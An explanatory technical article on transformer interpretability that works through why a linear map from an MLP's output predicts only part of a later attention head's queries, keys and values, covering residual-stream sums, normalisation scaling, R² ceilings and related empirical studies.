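# Why a linear read of an MLP's output explains only part of what later attention uses

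## What an attention head reads, and what a linear read of an MLP is

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers that predict the next token. The network keeps one vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feed-forward layers) apply a nonlinear function to each token's vector separately. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights.

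To study how one part of a trained model affects another, researchers in mechanistic interpretability commonly record an MLP's output on many tokens, along with the vectors that a head in a later layer computes for the same tokens. They then fit a linear map from the MLP's output to the head's vectors and check how well it predicts them. The map often predicts only part of what the head computes. The size of that part is easy to misinterpret without knowing what lies between the MLP and the head and what the fit measures.

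### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every attention layer and every MLP reads the stream and adds its own output to it. At any depth, then, the stream at one position is a plain sum:

x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

Here e is the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start. The first attention layer outputs a₁ and the first MLP outputs m₁, with later layers numbered the same way. The stream itself does no computation. A layer cannot overwrite what an earlier layer wrote, but it can cancel it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this to free up space in the stream.

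An MLP computes its output with two matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function between them:

m = W_out φ(W_in z + b_in) + b_out

The input z is a normalised copy of the stream, and φ acts on each coordinate separately. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses ReLU for φ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Other models use GeLU, a smoother function. Because φ is nonlinear, no single matrix can replace the whole MLP. A linear read starts from m, which is computed after φ is applied, so it doesn't need to reproduce φ, and φ's nonlinearity doesn't explain why linear reads fall short.

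### From the MLP's output to the next head

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes the pre-norm layout as the modern standard in large language models. In this layout each layer normalises its own copy of the stream before reading it, and adds its result F to the unnormalised original:

x_new = x + F(Norm(x))

*LayerRoPE* (2026) examines the normalisation weights of 16 pre-trained models and lists GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA-3 8B among the pre-norm ones.

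Take an MLP in one layer and a head in the next, both at the same token. The path between them runs as follows:

1. The MLP adds m to the stream. If r stands for everything else in the stream, the new stream is x = r + m.
2. The next attention layer copies x and normalises the copy: z = Norm(x).
3. The head multiplies z by three weight matrices of its own. This gives the query q = W_Q z, the key k = W_K z and the value v = W_V z.

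The head's attention score from token i to token j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j. The model divides the scores by a constant and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights, which depend on the queries and keys, determine where the head attends. The head uses them to average the values, which contain the information it copies.

An attention score depends on two tokens. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) treat the score as a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in one token's normalised stream when the other's is held fixed. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position before taking the dot product. A single map fitted across positions should therefore predict the query or key before rotation.

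Some models place normalisation elsewhere. The post-norm layout of the original transformer normalises the stream itself after the addition, so the stream is no longer a plain sum of layer outputs. Some newer models normalise a layer's output before adding it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula that applies one RMSNorm to each layer's input and another to its output. *LayerRoPE* notes that OLMo 2 computes x + Norm(f(x)), which does not normalise the layer's input. In a plain pre-norm model "the MLP's output" can mean only one vector, but in these newer models it can mean the vector before or after its own normalisation, and the two differ by a factor that changes from token to token.

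### The linear parts of normalisation, and the division

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm. For a vector x with d coordinates, the version in current transformers computes

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

The model learns the gain γ and the bias β during training. The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean. Written without a bias, their version is

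RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √( (1/d) Σ xᵢ² )

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm performs comparably to LayerNorm at a lower running time, and many later models adopted this simpler form. When the coordinates of x average to zero, the normalising step is the same in both.

Most of LayerNorm is linear. Subtracting the mean multiplies the stream by a fixed matrix, C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of ones. This removes the stream's component along 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, show how to move the subtraction into the layers that write to the stream. They centre each column of a layer's output matrix, and any output bias, so that its entries sum to zero. The layer's output then has zero mean for any input. A sum of zero-mean vectors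 also has zero mean, so treating each branch of the stream separately is enough. RMSNorm can then replace LayerNorm without changing what the model computes.

One can equally well fold the subtraction into the matrix that reads the stream. The gain is a diagonal matrix and merges with W_Q in the same way. The bias becomes a constant added to the query. Put together, the query of a head in a LayerNorm model is

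q = A x / s(x) + c, with A = W_Q diag(γ) C and c = W_Q β

The query also includes its own bias, if the model has one. Keys and values have the same form, with their own matrices. For RMSNorm without a bias, C and β drop out.

The matrix A and the constant c are the same for every token of every text, but the model computes the normalisation scale s(x), which is σ or RMS(x), afresh for each token from the whole vector. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that division by s(x) is the one step that neighbouring weights cannot absorb. Once training is over, batch normalisation, an older technique, divides by fixed averages taken from the training data, so neighbouring weights can absorb all of it.

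To see what the division does, suppose that an MLP writes m = (1, −1, −1, 1) on two different tokens. On the first token, the rest of the stream is (3, 1, −1, −3), so the sum is (4, 0, −2, −2) and the scale is √6, or about 2.45. On the second, the rest is three times as large, (9, 3, −3, −9), so the sum is (10, 2, −4, −8) and the scale is √46, or about 6.78. The head therefore receives the same MLP output multiplied by 0.41 on the first token and by 0.15 on the second.

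The division scales the whole vector by one positive number, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat it as a variable reweighting of everything that passes through the normalisation.

### Linear regression, probes and R²

A linear read is a linear map, the same for all inputs, from one layer's output m to a later quantity. Researchers can compute the map from the model's weights alone. Elhage and colleagues do this by multiplying the matrix one layer uses to write by the matrix another uses to read, and they call the product virtual weights. Researchers can also fit the map to data by linear regression, which chooses a matrix B and a constant b to minimize the squared error between Bm + b and the recorded values of the later quantity.

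The two maps can differ because virtual weights describe a single path through the network, while a regression uses anything that varies with m, which can include the contributions of other layers. If an attention layer tends to write a certain vector whenever the MLP writes m, the fitted map will include some of the attention layer's effect as well as the MLP's.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from recorded activations. The property is often a label they choose, such as a word's part of speech. A linear probe applies one linear map, followed by a threshold or a softmax if the target is a label. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own.

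For numerical targets the usual measure of success is explained variance, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose one coordinate of a head's query takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens, and a linear read predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8. The mean of the actual values is 5, so the squared deviations from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20. The squared errors of the read are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which sum to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Predicting the mean every time would give an R² of 0, and a read with larger squared error than that would give a negative R². For a whole query vector, researchers either sum the squares over all coordinates before computing R² or average the R² of each coordinate, and the two methods can give different results.

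The four tokens must be held out, meaning that B and b were fitted without them. When the MLP's output has 768 coordinates, a regression can usually match any target exactly on 700 tokens, even a target made of random numbers, so we need new tokens to test whether the map has captured anything.

### What the output contains, what a head could extract, and what it uses

A reader might draw conclusions from a figure such as 0.9 about three different things: what information the MLP's output contains, what a head could extract from it, and what a particular head uses.

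The output contains a property if some function, linear or not, can recover the property from m. A linear read can miss the property entirely. Suppose two coordinates of m are equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the property is present only in the first two cases. A nonlinear probe can recover it perfectly by checking which coordinate is nonzero, but the best linear regression has an R² of 0 because the positive and negative cases cancel. A low linear score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

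A head is more limited than an arbitrary function because its queries, keys and values are low-dimensional linear functions of the normalised stream. Elhage and colleagues worked mostly with models that have 12 heads of 64 dimensions each and a stream of 768 dimensions. The query matrix of one such head sends a subspace of at least 704 dimensions to zero. A head could extract from m whatever some choice of matrices of this shape would pick up, but it has to extract it from the sum r + m, and other layers may have written along the same directions.

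What a head uses depends on its learned matrices. A linear probe may recover a property from m with an R² of 1 while the head's W_Q, W_K and W_V all map the relevant direction to zero. This head then makes no use of the property, even though a head with different matrices could read it. To establish use, researchers have to look at the head's weights or intervene, for example by removing m from the stream and observing how the query changes.

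A regression from m to the recorded query comes closer to measuring use than a probe for a chosen label does, because its target is something the head computes. But it still measures only how well m predicts the query. A high score can come partly from other layers whose outputs vary with m, and the score can be low even when m has a large effect on the query, if the rest of the stream has a large effect too.

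### Adjacent and distant heads

The path from m to a head's query depends greatly on how far the head is from the MLP. For a head in the attention layer directly after the MLP, only one normalisation lies between m and the query, so the formula q = A x / s(x) + c, with x = r + m, describes the path completely. A researcher with access to the weights can write down every term.

When whole layers separate the MLP from a distant head, those layers read m along with the rest of the stream, apply their own softmaxes and nonlinear functions, and add the results to the stream. The stream still contains m as a term in the sum, but it now also contains quantities that later layers computed from m, and possibly a partial cancellation of m. The share of the total that comes from m may shrink as well. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes the stream in pre-norm models as growing with depth, so a fixed early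 output would make up less and less of what each normalisation divides. If a linear read from m to a distant head explains only part of what the head uses, any of these effects could be responsible, so we can't infer much about normalisation from the low figure alone.

The adjacent head's query is a fixed matrix applied to the sum of m and the rest of the stream, r, divided by a single positive number, the scale s(x). A linear map from m to the query generally has an R² below 1, even though linear regression can represent a fixed matrix exactly and m enters the sum unaltered. The formula leaves two possible sources for the unexplained variance, r and s(x), since m alone determines neither.

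## What the algebra puts between an MLP's output and a later head

A head's keys have the same form as its queries. In the attention layer directly after an MLP, the key at a token is

k = A(m + r)/s + c

Let m be the MLP's output, r the rest of the stream and s the normalisation scale, while A and c now stand for the key's matrix and constant. The key is then Am/s + Ar/s + c. For a key, query or value in the next layer, only r and s lower the R² of a linear read from m. For a target further on, such as an attention score, a softmax weight or a key several layers later, other steps lower it too.

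### Sources of the gap

Holding s constant isolates the effect of r. If Am and Ar are also uncorrelated, R² equals the share of the key's variance that comes from m. If m is one of ten uncorrelated terms that contribute equally, the best linear read has an R² of 0.1, even though every step from m to the key is linear. When r correlates with m, the fitted map includes some of r's effect, and R² no longer equals m's own share. The size of that share in a real head has to be measured.

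For a head several layers later, r also contains what the layers in between computed from m. A linear read captures only the part of that contribution that varies linearly with m.

An attention score also depends on the query, and a linear read of the MLP's output at the key's token has no information about the query. A single map for all tokens can therefore only use an average query. The MLP may also write to both the query's token and the key's token, and the score then contains a product of its two outputs. If these outputs are independent and have mean zero, their product is uncorrelated with each of them, so a linear read explains none of it.

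Adding the same amount to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax's output. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the weights 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do scores of 101, 102 and 103. The constant c in the keys adds q · c to every score of a given query, so it has no effect on where the head attends. A linear read can therefore have a low R² on raw scores because it misses a term that doesn't affect attention. Subtracting each query's mean score before computing R² removes this problem. The softmax also makes differences in score matter less once one key is far ahead. With two keys, raising one key's lead from 0 to 2 moves its weight from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising the lead from 6 to 8 adds only 0.002.

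Position rotations can lower R² when researchers fit one linear map to rotated keys from many positions. Suppose a pair of key coordinates points in all directions equally often, and the rotation angles are spread evenly from −90° to 90°, independently of the key. The best single map applies the average of these rotations, which multiplies the pair's length by 2/π. R² is then (2/π)², or about 0.41, even if m completely determines the unrotated key. If the angles are spread over the full circle, the average rotation is zero and so is R². Predicting the key before rotation avoids this loss. A score depends on the distance between its two tokens, so the equivalent precaution is to fit each distance separately.

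### A scale that varies independently of the MLP's output

To isolate the cost of normalisation, set r aside and let u be one coordinate of Am. Write g for 1/s, so that the target is gu. Assume that u has mean zero and that g is independent of m. With E[·] for the average over tokens, linear regression of gu on u finds the slope

E[gu · u] / E[u²] = E[g]

The prediction E[g]u has variance E[g]²E[u²], and the target has variance E[g²]E[u²]. Their ratio is

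R² = E[g]² / E[g²] = 1/(1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation of 1/s (its standard deviation divided by its mean). The last step uses E[g²] = E[g]² + Var(g).

| CV of 1/s | Highest R² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The loss in R² grows with the square of the CV, so modest variation lowers R² only slightly. In the earlier example with four coordinates, the scale was 2.45 on one token and 6.78 on the other. If a model used these two scales equally often, the CV of 1/s would be 0.47 and the ceiling on R² would be 0.82, although one scale is nearly three times the other. With two equally common scales, the CV can't reach 1, so the ceiling on R² stays above 0.5 however far apart they are. A lower ceiling would require 1/s to be far larger on a small minority of tokens than on the rest.

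The ceiling also holds for nonlinear predictors. Since g is independent of m, the best prediction of gu from m is E[g]u, which is linear in m. A larger probe trained on m would therefore do no better, but a predictor that also received s could recover the target exactly.

The assumption that u has mean zero matters more than it may seem. If u has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the same steps give

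R² = 1/(1 + CV²(1 + μ²/σ²))

A varying scale turns the mean of u into additional variation that m can't predict. If the scale has a CV of 0.3 and the mean of u is twice its standard deviation, the ceiling falls from 0.92 to 0.69. The MLP's output bias contributes to this mean, as does anything else the MLP writes on every token.

We can now put r back. Let p be the share of the variance of A(m + r) that comes from m, and assume that Am and Ar have mean zero, are uncorrelated with each other and are independent of s. The ceiling becomes

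R² = p/(1 + CV²)

With p = 0.6 and a CV of 0.3, R² is 0.55. Normalisation accounts for only about 0.05 of the missing 0.45, because R² would be 0.60 even with a constant scale. For normalisation alone to lower R² to 0.55, the CV would have to be about 0.9.

The formula also covers an attention score whose query varies independently of the key. Suppose that m determines the key, and that the key has mean zero and equal variance in all directions. The best linear read of the score uses the mean query, and its R² is again 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is now the root-mean-square distance of the queries from their mean, divided by the length of that mean. If the queries average to zero, R² is zero, however strongly the key affects each score. When the query and the key's scale both vary, independently of each other and of the key's content, R² is the product of their two 1/(1 + CV²) factors. A CV of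 1 for the query and 0.3 for the scale gives 0.50 × 0.92, or 0.46, with most of the loss coming from the query.

### When the MLP's own output drives the scale

Independence can only be approximate, because the model computes s from a vector that includes m. For RMSNorm,

s² = (|m|² + 2 m·r + |r|²)/d

An MLP output that is orthogonal to r and a tenth as long raises s by about 0.5%, so the approximation is good when the MLP's output is small. It fails when m is large and its length varies.

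Take an MLP that writes an amount u along a single direction, and let the rest of the stream be orthogonal to that direction with a constant length a. Apart from a fixed factor, the head receives

u/√(u² + a²)

This function is nearly linear while u is small compared with a, and saturates as u grows. For a = 1, outputs of 1, 2 and 4 reach the head as 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97. If u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best linear read has an R² of 0.98 for a = 2, 0.93 for a = 1, 0.85 for a = 0.5 and 0.70 for a = 0.1. As a goes to 0, the head receives only the sign of u. The covariance of u with its sign is the average of |u|, which is √(2/π). Both variables have variance 1, so R² falls towards the square of this covariance, 2/π, or about 0.64.

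This scale preserves the information in m, which an independent scale would not. The amount u determines what the head receives, and a sufficiently flexible nonlinear probe trained on m would reach an R² of 1.

The limit of 0.64 depends on both the single direction and the Gaussian distribution. If m is Gaussian with equal variance in n directions and r is negligible, the limit rises to 0.79 for n = 2 and 0.95 for n = 10, because the length of a vector with many independent coordinates varies little. Rare large outputs lower the linear R². If u is ±1 on 99% of tokens and ±30 on the remaining 1%, and a is close to 0, it is 0.17. Such cases are worth checking because *KiteNorm* (2026) cites evidence that large activations can spread through pre-norm models at scale.

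Winsor's post *re examining layernorm* argues that this division is a nonlinearity comparable to the activation function in an MLP. The function it produces depends on the linear map placed before it. If the map stretches points on a circle about fivefold in one direction, the division pushes most of them towards −1 or 1 and so approximates a sign function. If the map shifts the points instead, the result resembles an absolute value. Winsor also trained a network three units wide, with this division as its only nonlinearity, to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. These demonstrations use two or three dimensions, where one coordinate can easily dominate the length. They show what the division can compute, but they don't measure how nonlinear it makes the path from one MLP to one head in a stream with hundreds of dimensions.

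Saturation also appears in a model built to count. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, analyse a single attention layer that has to report how many spaces a text contains. In the version that normalises the attention output, each space adds the same vector to a fixed starting vector. If ω is the length of one such step relative to the starting vector, and the two are orthogonal, a linear read-out of the normalised sum returns

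n/√(1 + ω²n²)

instead of the true count n. With ω = 0.01, a count of 10 comes out as 9.95 and a count of 100 as 70.7. Making ω smaller straightens the curve, but it also squeezes the counts together, so the read-out needs larger weights to separate them. Shaffy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed stream size and without a learned gain, the weights have to grow as the maximum length to the power 3/2. A linear read can thus be accurate over any limited range in which the signal stays small beside the rest of the vector, and one fitted on that range will fail on larger signals.

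### Independent subspaces and the shared scale

A head may read only a small part of the stream, but the scale it receives depends on the whole vector. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, argue that this can disturb circuits, which are groups of components that carry out an identifiable step of a computation. Their example is a stream with three parts: one for the token's position, one for its type and one for the type of the previous token. A head that looks for the previous token needs only the position part. Without normalisation, a fixed projection extracts it exactly. With pre-norm, the same projection gives

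x_pos / |x_pos + x_type + x_prev|

The head's input now changes with the token's type, even though the projection removes the type's direction. The input avoids this dependence only if the sum has the same length for every combination of position, type and previous type. Menary and colleagues prove that the parts must then be orthogonal to one another and each have a constant length, so each part lies on its own sphere. This restricts what the stream can represent, because each part loses one degree of freedom. For example, a three-dimensional part can vary only over a two-dimensional surface.

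Menary and colleagues call a part of the stream a semantic subspace if it could determine a head's attention on its own. Their theorem therefore concerns heads that need to depend on only one part. It does not imply that a trained model contains such heads or needs exact independence.

The effect of interference depends on whether it changes the scale of queries, keys or values. Changing a query's scale multiplies all of its scores by the same positive number, which makes attention sharper or flatter but leaves the same token with the highest score. Changing the scale of one key relative to another can change which token scores highest. Menary and colleagues use the term "circuit collapse" for cases where this makes a head that attends almost entirely to one token switch to a different one. Suppose that all keys have about the same length, that the best key points in the query's direction,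 and that interference lengthens another key by 10% relative to the best one. The lengthened key then scores higher if its direction is within about 25 degrees of the query's. Moderate changes in scale therefore don't change the top-scoring token when the keys are well separated. However, a 10% change in the scale of the attended value changes the head's output by 10%.

Menary and colleagues tested how sensitive a trained model is to such changes. They trained a 10-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional stream to add and subtract lists of two- or three-digit integers, reading the problem character by character. They first measured the lengths of the stream vectors that each head attended to, giving more weight to those that received more attention and excluding each sequence's first token. About 90% of the lengths lay within 20% of the median. If the lengths were normally distributed, their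 CV would be about 0.12. A scale that varied this much independently of m would lower the R² ceiling only to about 0.985.

They then added random noise to the lengths of the queries, keys and messages (the vectors a head adds to the stream). Noise of 1% in all layers lowered the share of correctly predicted characters by 10% or more. The same amount of noise had little effect when they added it only to the queries and keys of sharply focused heads, as the theory predicts for heads that put almost all their weight on one token. When they perturbed each layer separately, 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns collapsed once the noise reached 11%. In two variants of the model, the same share collapsed at 7.5% and 5.5%.

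A CV of 0.01 lowers the ceiling on R² by only 0.0001, yet noise of that size considerably damaged the model's answers. Small errors accumulate over ten layers, and R² at a single head does not measure that accumulation, so a high R² does not show that the error is harmless. The noise also differed from the real scale, which is a fixed function of the stream and was present throughout training, so the model could adapt to it. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to an artificial disturbance, and Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe interference between subspaces directly.

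Their comparison with another architecture gives no sign that the shared scale is harmful. They trained a model that normalises the queries, keys and values after the projections, so that parts the head does not read cannot affect the scale. This model was about as accurate as the pre-norm model on familiar kinds of problem (91.0% against 91.4%), but less accurate on sums longer than any in training (46.8% against 66.7%).

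### Linear with respect to what?

Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to the common description of a transformer's residual stream as linear. The stream at a late layer is linear in the sense that it is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, each with a weight of 1. But if a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at some layer, every layer between there and a later layer receives a different input and computes a different output, so the change at the later layer is neither v nor a simple function of v. The nonlinear function in the MLPs, the division in normalisation and the mixing of tokens by attention all contribute, and Hewitt considers the MLPs and normalisation the main causes. He adds that a network without any residual connections is linear in the same sense, with a weight of 1 on its last layer and 0 on all the others. He concludes that methods which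 add vectors to the stream should be judged by how well they work, not justified by the architecture.

Elhage and colleagues take the opposing view. They describe the stream as having "a deeply linear structure" and leave normalisation out of their equations, on the grounds that neighbouring weights can absorb it "up to a variable scaling". A footnote in the same article uses the phrase "up to a constant scalar" instead. That wording is correct for the single token the footnote describes, because the scalar is the same for every coordinate of one token's vector, but the scalar varies between tokens. Even a designer who sets every weight by hand can't remove this variation. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, stores each vector together with its negative so that the mean is zero, but LayerNorm still leaves a factor that depends on the input.

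We can test both positions with the formula for the adjacent head. Given the recorded value of s, the key splits exactly into Am/s, Ar/s and the constant. This supports Elhage and colleagues' view that a key can be divided into contributions despite normalisation. If a regression does not receive s, their approximation multiplies its fit by 1/(1 + CV²) under the assumptions above, a small loss when the scale varies little.

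Interventions are harder to predict. If v is added to the stream x just before the head, and the scale changes from s to s′, the key changes by

Av/s′ + Ax(1/s′ − 1/s)

The term Ax(1/s′ − 1/s) is the rescaling of everything already in the stream. In the example with m = (1, −1, −1, 1) and r = (3, 1, −1, −3), a head that reads the first coordinate receives 4/2.45, or 1.63, of which m contributes 0.41. Removing m lowers the scale to 2.24, and the head receives 3/2.24, or 1.34. Its input falls by 0.29, not the 0.41 a researcher would predict with a frozen scale, because the smaller scale makes the remaining vector about 10% larger. Hewitt's warning therefore applies even with no layer in between.

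But his conclusion that the linear structure does not significantly help researchers is too strong for the adjacent head. There, the departure from linearity is a single number per token, which anyone who has the stream vector can compute before and after the intervention. His objection applies fully to distant heads, because the layers in between respond to v in ways that no single number summarises.

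Hewitt also rejects the idea that an MLP performs a "linear write", meaning that its contribution is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each hidden unit. He is right for his formula, which normalises the MLP's output. In the plain pre-norm layout, the output is not normalised and is linear in the hidden activations apart from a bias, so his objection does not hold there.

### How many normalisations lie on the path

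In plain pre-norm models, the direct path from an MLP to any later head crosses exactly one normalisation, the one at the head's input. Distance doesn't matter because these models don't normalise the stream itself between layers. In a post-norm model, an MLP's output passes through one normalisation before the next attention layer, three before the attention layer after that, and two more for every further pair of layers. *KiteNorm* also describes a mixed layout of post-norm layers followed by pre-norm layers, where the count depends on the MLP's position.

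The layout that normalises each layer's output as well as its input is known as sandwich or peri-layernorm. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) writes it as

y = x + Norm(Module(Norm(x)))

A read from the MLP's raw output now has to account for two divisions, one more than a read from the vector that enters the stream. The extra scale depends only on the MLP's output, so a nonlinear function of the raw output can compute it. The output normalisation also keeps the vector's length roughly constant, apart from the learned gain. This limits how much m can change the scale at the next head.

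*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 as using this layout. For OLMo 2, this conflicts with the formula in *LayerRoPE*, which leaves the input unnormalised. If *LayerRoPE* is right, no division occurs between the vector that enters the stream and the next head's key projection. Anyone fitting a linear read should therefore check the model's code first.

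Some models add a further normalisation to the queries and keys after the head has computed them. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. Two divisions then lie between the stream and the key in a pre-norm model, but one of them cancels. With RMSNorm and no biases, the key before its own normalisation is Ax/s. Dividing it by its root mean square gives

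(Ax/s) / RMS(Ax/s) = Ax / RMS(Ax)

apart from the tiny constant ε and a learned gain. The scale of the whole stream drops out, and a scale computed from the head's own key replaces it. Parts of the stream that A maps to zero no longer affect the key, which removes the interference that Menary and colleagues describe. The new scale comes from a much shorter vector, however, often with 64 or 128 coordinates. If one MLP supplies most of a head's key, its output will drive this scale more easily than it could drive the scale of the full stream, so saturation becomes more likely.

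| Layout | From the MLP's raw output to the adjacent key | From the vector added to the stream to that key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pre-norm | 1 | 1 |
| Input and output normalised | 2 | 1 |
| Output normalised only | 1 | 0 |
| Plain pre-norm with normalised queries and keys | 2, of which 1 cancels | 2, of which 1 cancels |

*QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows in practice that nearly all of this normalisation can be absorbed into fixed weights. The paper uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token in place of its full keys. To normalise the keys without needing the full keys again, Han and colleagues moved the learned gain into the query's weights and stored one additional number, the inverse scale, for each token and each group of heads that share keys. The scores are the same as with explicit normalisation, apart from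 rounding. In their benchmark, the additional numbers added 2 MB to a 72 MB store per layer on each processor. Their design splits each key into a content part and a part that carries the position rotation, and normalises the two separately. A score in such a model is therefore a sum of two products with different scales, and knowing only one scale is not enough to correct the whole score.

Normalising queries and keys also removes information that attention otherwise uses. An attention score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer query makes attention sharper, and a longer key increases the magnitude of that token's score with every query. Tao and colleagues tested whether models rely on key length by swapping the lengths of keys at the same position in different texts, without changing their directions. The swap raised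 prediction loss by 0.188 in a standard model with 190 million parameters, but by only 0.00012 in a model with normalised queries and keys. Key length evidently matters in the standard model, but it depends on both the length of Ax and the division by s, and the test does not separate their effects.

The models that Tao and colleagues describe do not normalise values, so a head's value at a token still depends on the scale of the whole residual stream, while its key at that token does not. The most that a linear read of one MLP's output can explain can therefore differ between that head's keys and its values.

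## What linear maps and probes fitted to recorded activations find

The formulas above give a ceiling on R² based on the MLP's share of a key's variance and the spread of the normalisation scale. The direct way to check them is to record an MLP's output m in a trained model and regress a later head's queries, keys, values or scores on it. A limited search of preprints found no study that does this, so the evidence is indirect and comes from studies that each cover part of the path from an MLP to a head. Some researchers have regressed one layer's keys on another's, or a late stream on an early one. Others have replaced single layers with linear maps, or trained probes on the vectors that heads read.

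### Keys predicted from earlier keys

The closest design comes from work on memory compression. While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Cache Me If You Must*, Shutova, Malinovskii and colleagues (2025) measured how well a linear map can predict part of this store from the rest. They fitted the maps to keys and values recorded from Llama-3.2-3B on a sample of web text, then measured explained variance on held-out sequences.

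A layer's keys were highly predictable from the previous layer's keys. The error was similar to that of a compression method that keeps 2 bits per number, which usually explains about 0.89 of the variance. Values were harder to predict, though the previous layer's values explained more than half of their variance. Accuracy fell quickly when predicting from two or three layers back, and adding those layers to the previous one made almost no difference. Keys and values at earlier tokens predicted little.

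Shutova and colleagues attribute the dependence to the residual stream. The stream changes between two successive attention layers only by what one attention layer and one MLP add to it, and each attention layer computes its keys from the stream with a linear map.

If the earlier keys already explain 0.89 of the later keys' variance, adding the MLP's output m as a further input can raise R² by at most 0.11. For values, the limit is nearly 0.5. These limits apply only to what m adds to the earlier keys or values. A regression on m alone could still have a high R², because the MLP computes m from the same stream and m therefore varies with it.

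The high R² for keys also says little about how much the normalisation scale varies. Let x′ be the stream at the earlier attention layer and s′ its scale. The earlier keys are a linear function of x′/s′. The later keys contain Ax′/s, which we can write as

Ax′/s = (s′/s) · A(x′/s′)

The linear map needs only the ratio s′/s to stay roughly constant across tokens. If the streams of all tokens grow by about the same factor from one layer to the next, this ratio barely changes between tokens, even when s varies widely. But the MLP adds its output to the stream without normalizing it, so the output's contribution, Am/s, is subject to the full variation of s.

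This problem doesn't arise between heads in the same layer. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear regression to predict one head's queries, keys or values from those of other heads in the same or earlier layers. For Llama-3.1 8B, on about 30,000 tokens of web text, the mean R² for keys was 0.76 with the five best predictors for each head and 0.71 with three. With a single predictor, the paper gives a median of 0.57 in one place and about 0.50 in another. It doesn't mention held-out tokens, but overfitting can't explain the 0.76. Five heads of 128 coordinates supply only 640 inputs, so a regression on 30,000 tokens would reach an R² of only about 0.02 on a random target.

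In trained models, the heads that best predict a given head's keys are mostly in the same layer. Heads in the same layer read the same normalised stream, so their keys are divided by the same s. If one head's matrix is A and another's is B = CA for some fixed matrix C, then C predicts the second head's keys exactly from the first's, however much s varies. The R² of 0.76 therefore measures how much the heads' matrices overlap, and normalisation does not lower it.

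The overlap arises in training. In a randomly initialised Llama-3.1 8B, the average R² between single heads was below 0.05. This is explained by a theorem in the same paper, which shows that if the input varies equally in all directions, a random head with k coordinates captures about k/d of the variance of another random head, where d is the size of the stream. With k = 128 and d = 4,096, this is about 0.03. During the training of OLMo 2, the key matrices within each layer increasingly overlapped, the query matrices did so more slowly, and the value matrices hardly overlapped.

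This pattern suggests that a linear read will usually do better on keys than on values, as Shutova and colleagues also found between layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, reconstructing half of the key heads with linear maps lowered average accuracy on mathematics tasks by 1.97 percentage points, while reconstructing half of the value heads lowered it by 4.30 points.

### Why maps between whole streams score high

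Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted linear maps from the stream at one layer to the stream at every later layer. Their main models were a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They fitted the maps on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and evaluated them on another 3,000 sentences. Their baseline was the earlier stream unchanged, as if the layers in between did nothing.

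The fitted maps had a higher R² than the unchanged stream throughout both models. In BERT, the unchanged stream had almost no predictive value between most layers. Up to layer 44 of GPT-2, next-token predictions made from the mapped stream also matched the model's actual top choice more often than those made from the unchanged stream, by more than 20 percentage points.

A high R² between streams comes largely from the architecture, because each layer adds its output to the existing stream. Suppose a stream has variance 1 and the next layer adds an unrelated output with variance 0.1. The original stream still explains 1/1.1, or 0.91, of the new stream's variance. After ten such layers, it explains 0.5. A linear map from the original stream to any one layer's output would have an R² of 0, and a linear map from the output of the first of these ten layers to the final stream would have an R²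 of only 0.1/2, or 0.05. For the same model, R² can therefore be very different for a map between streams and a map from a single layer's output.

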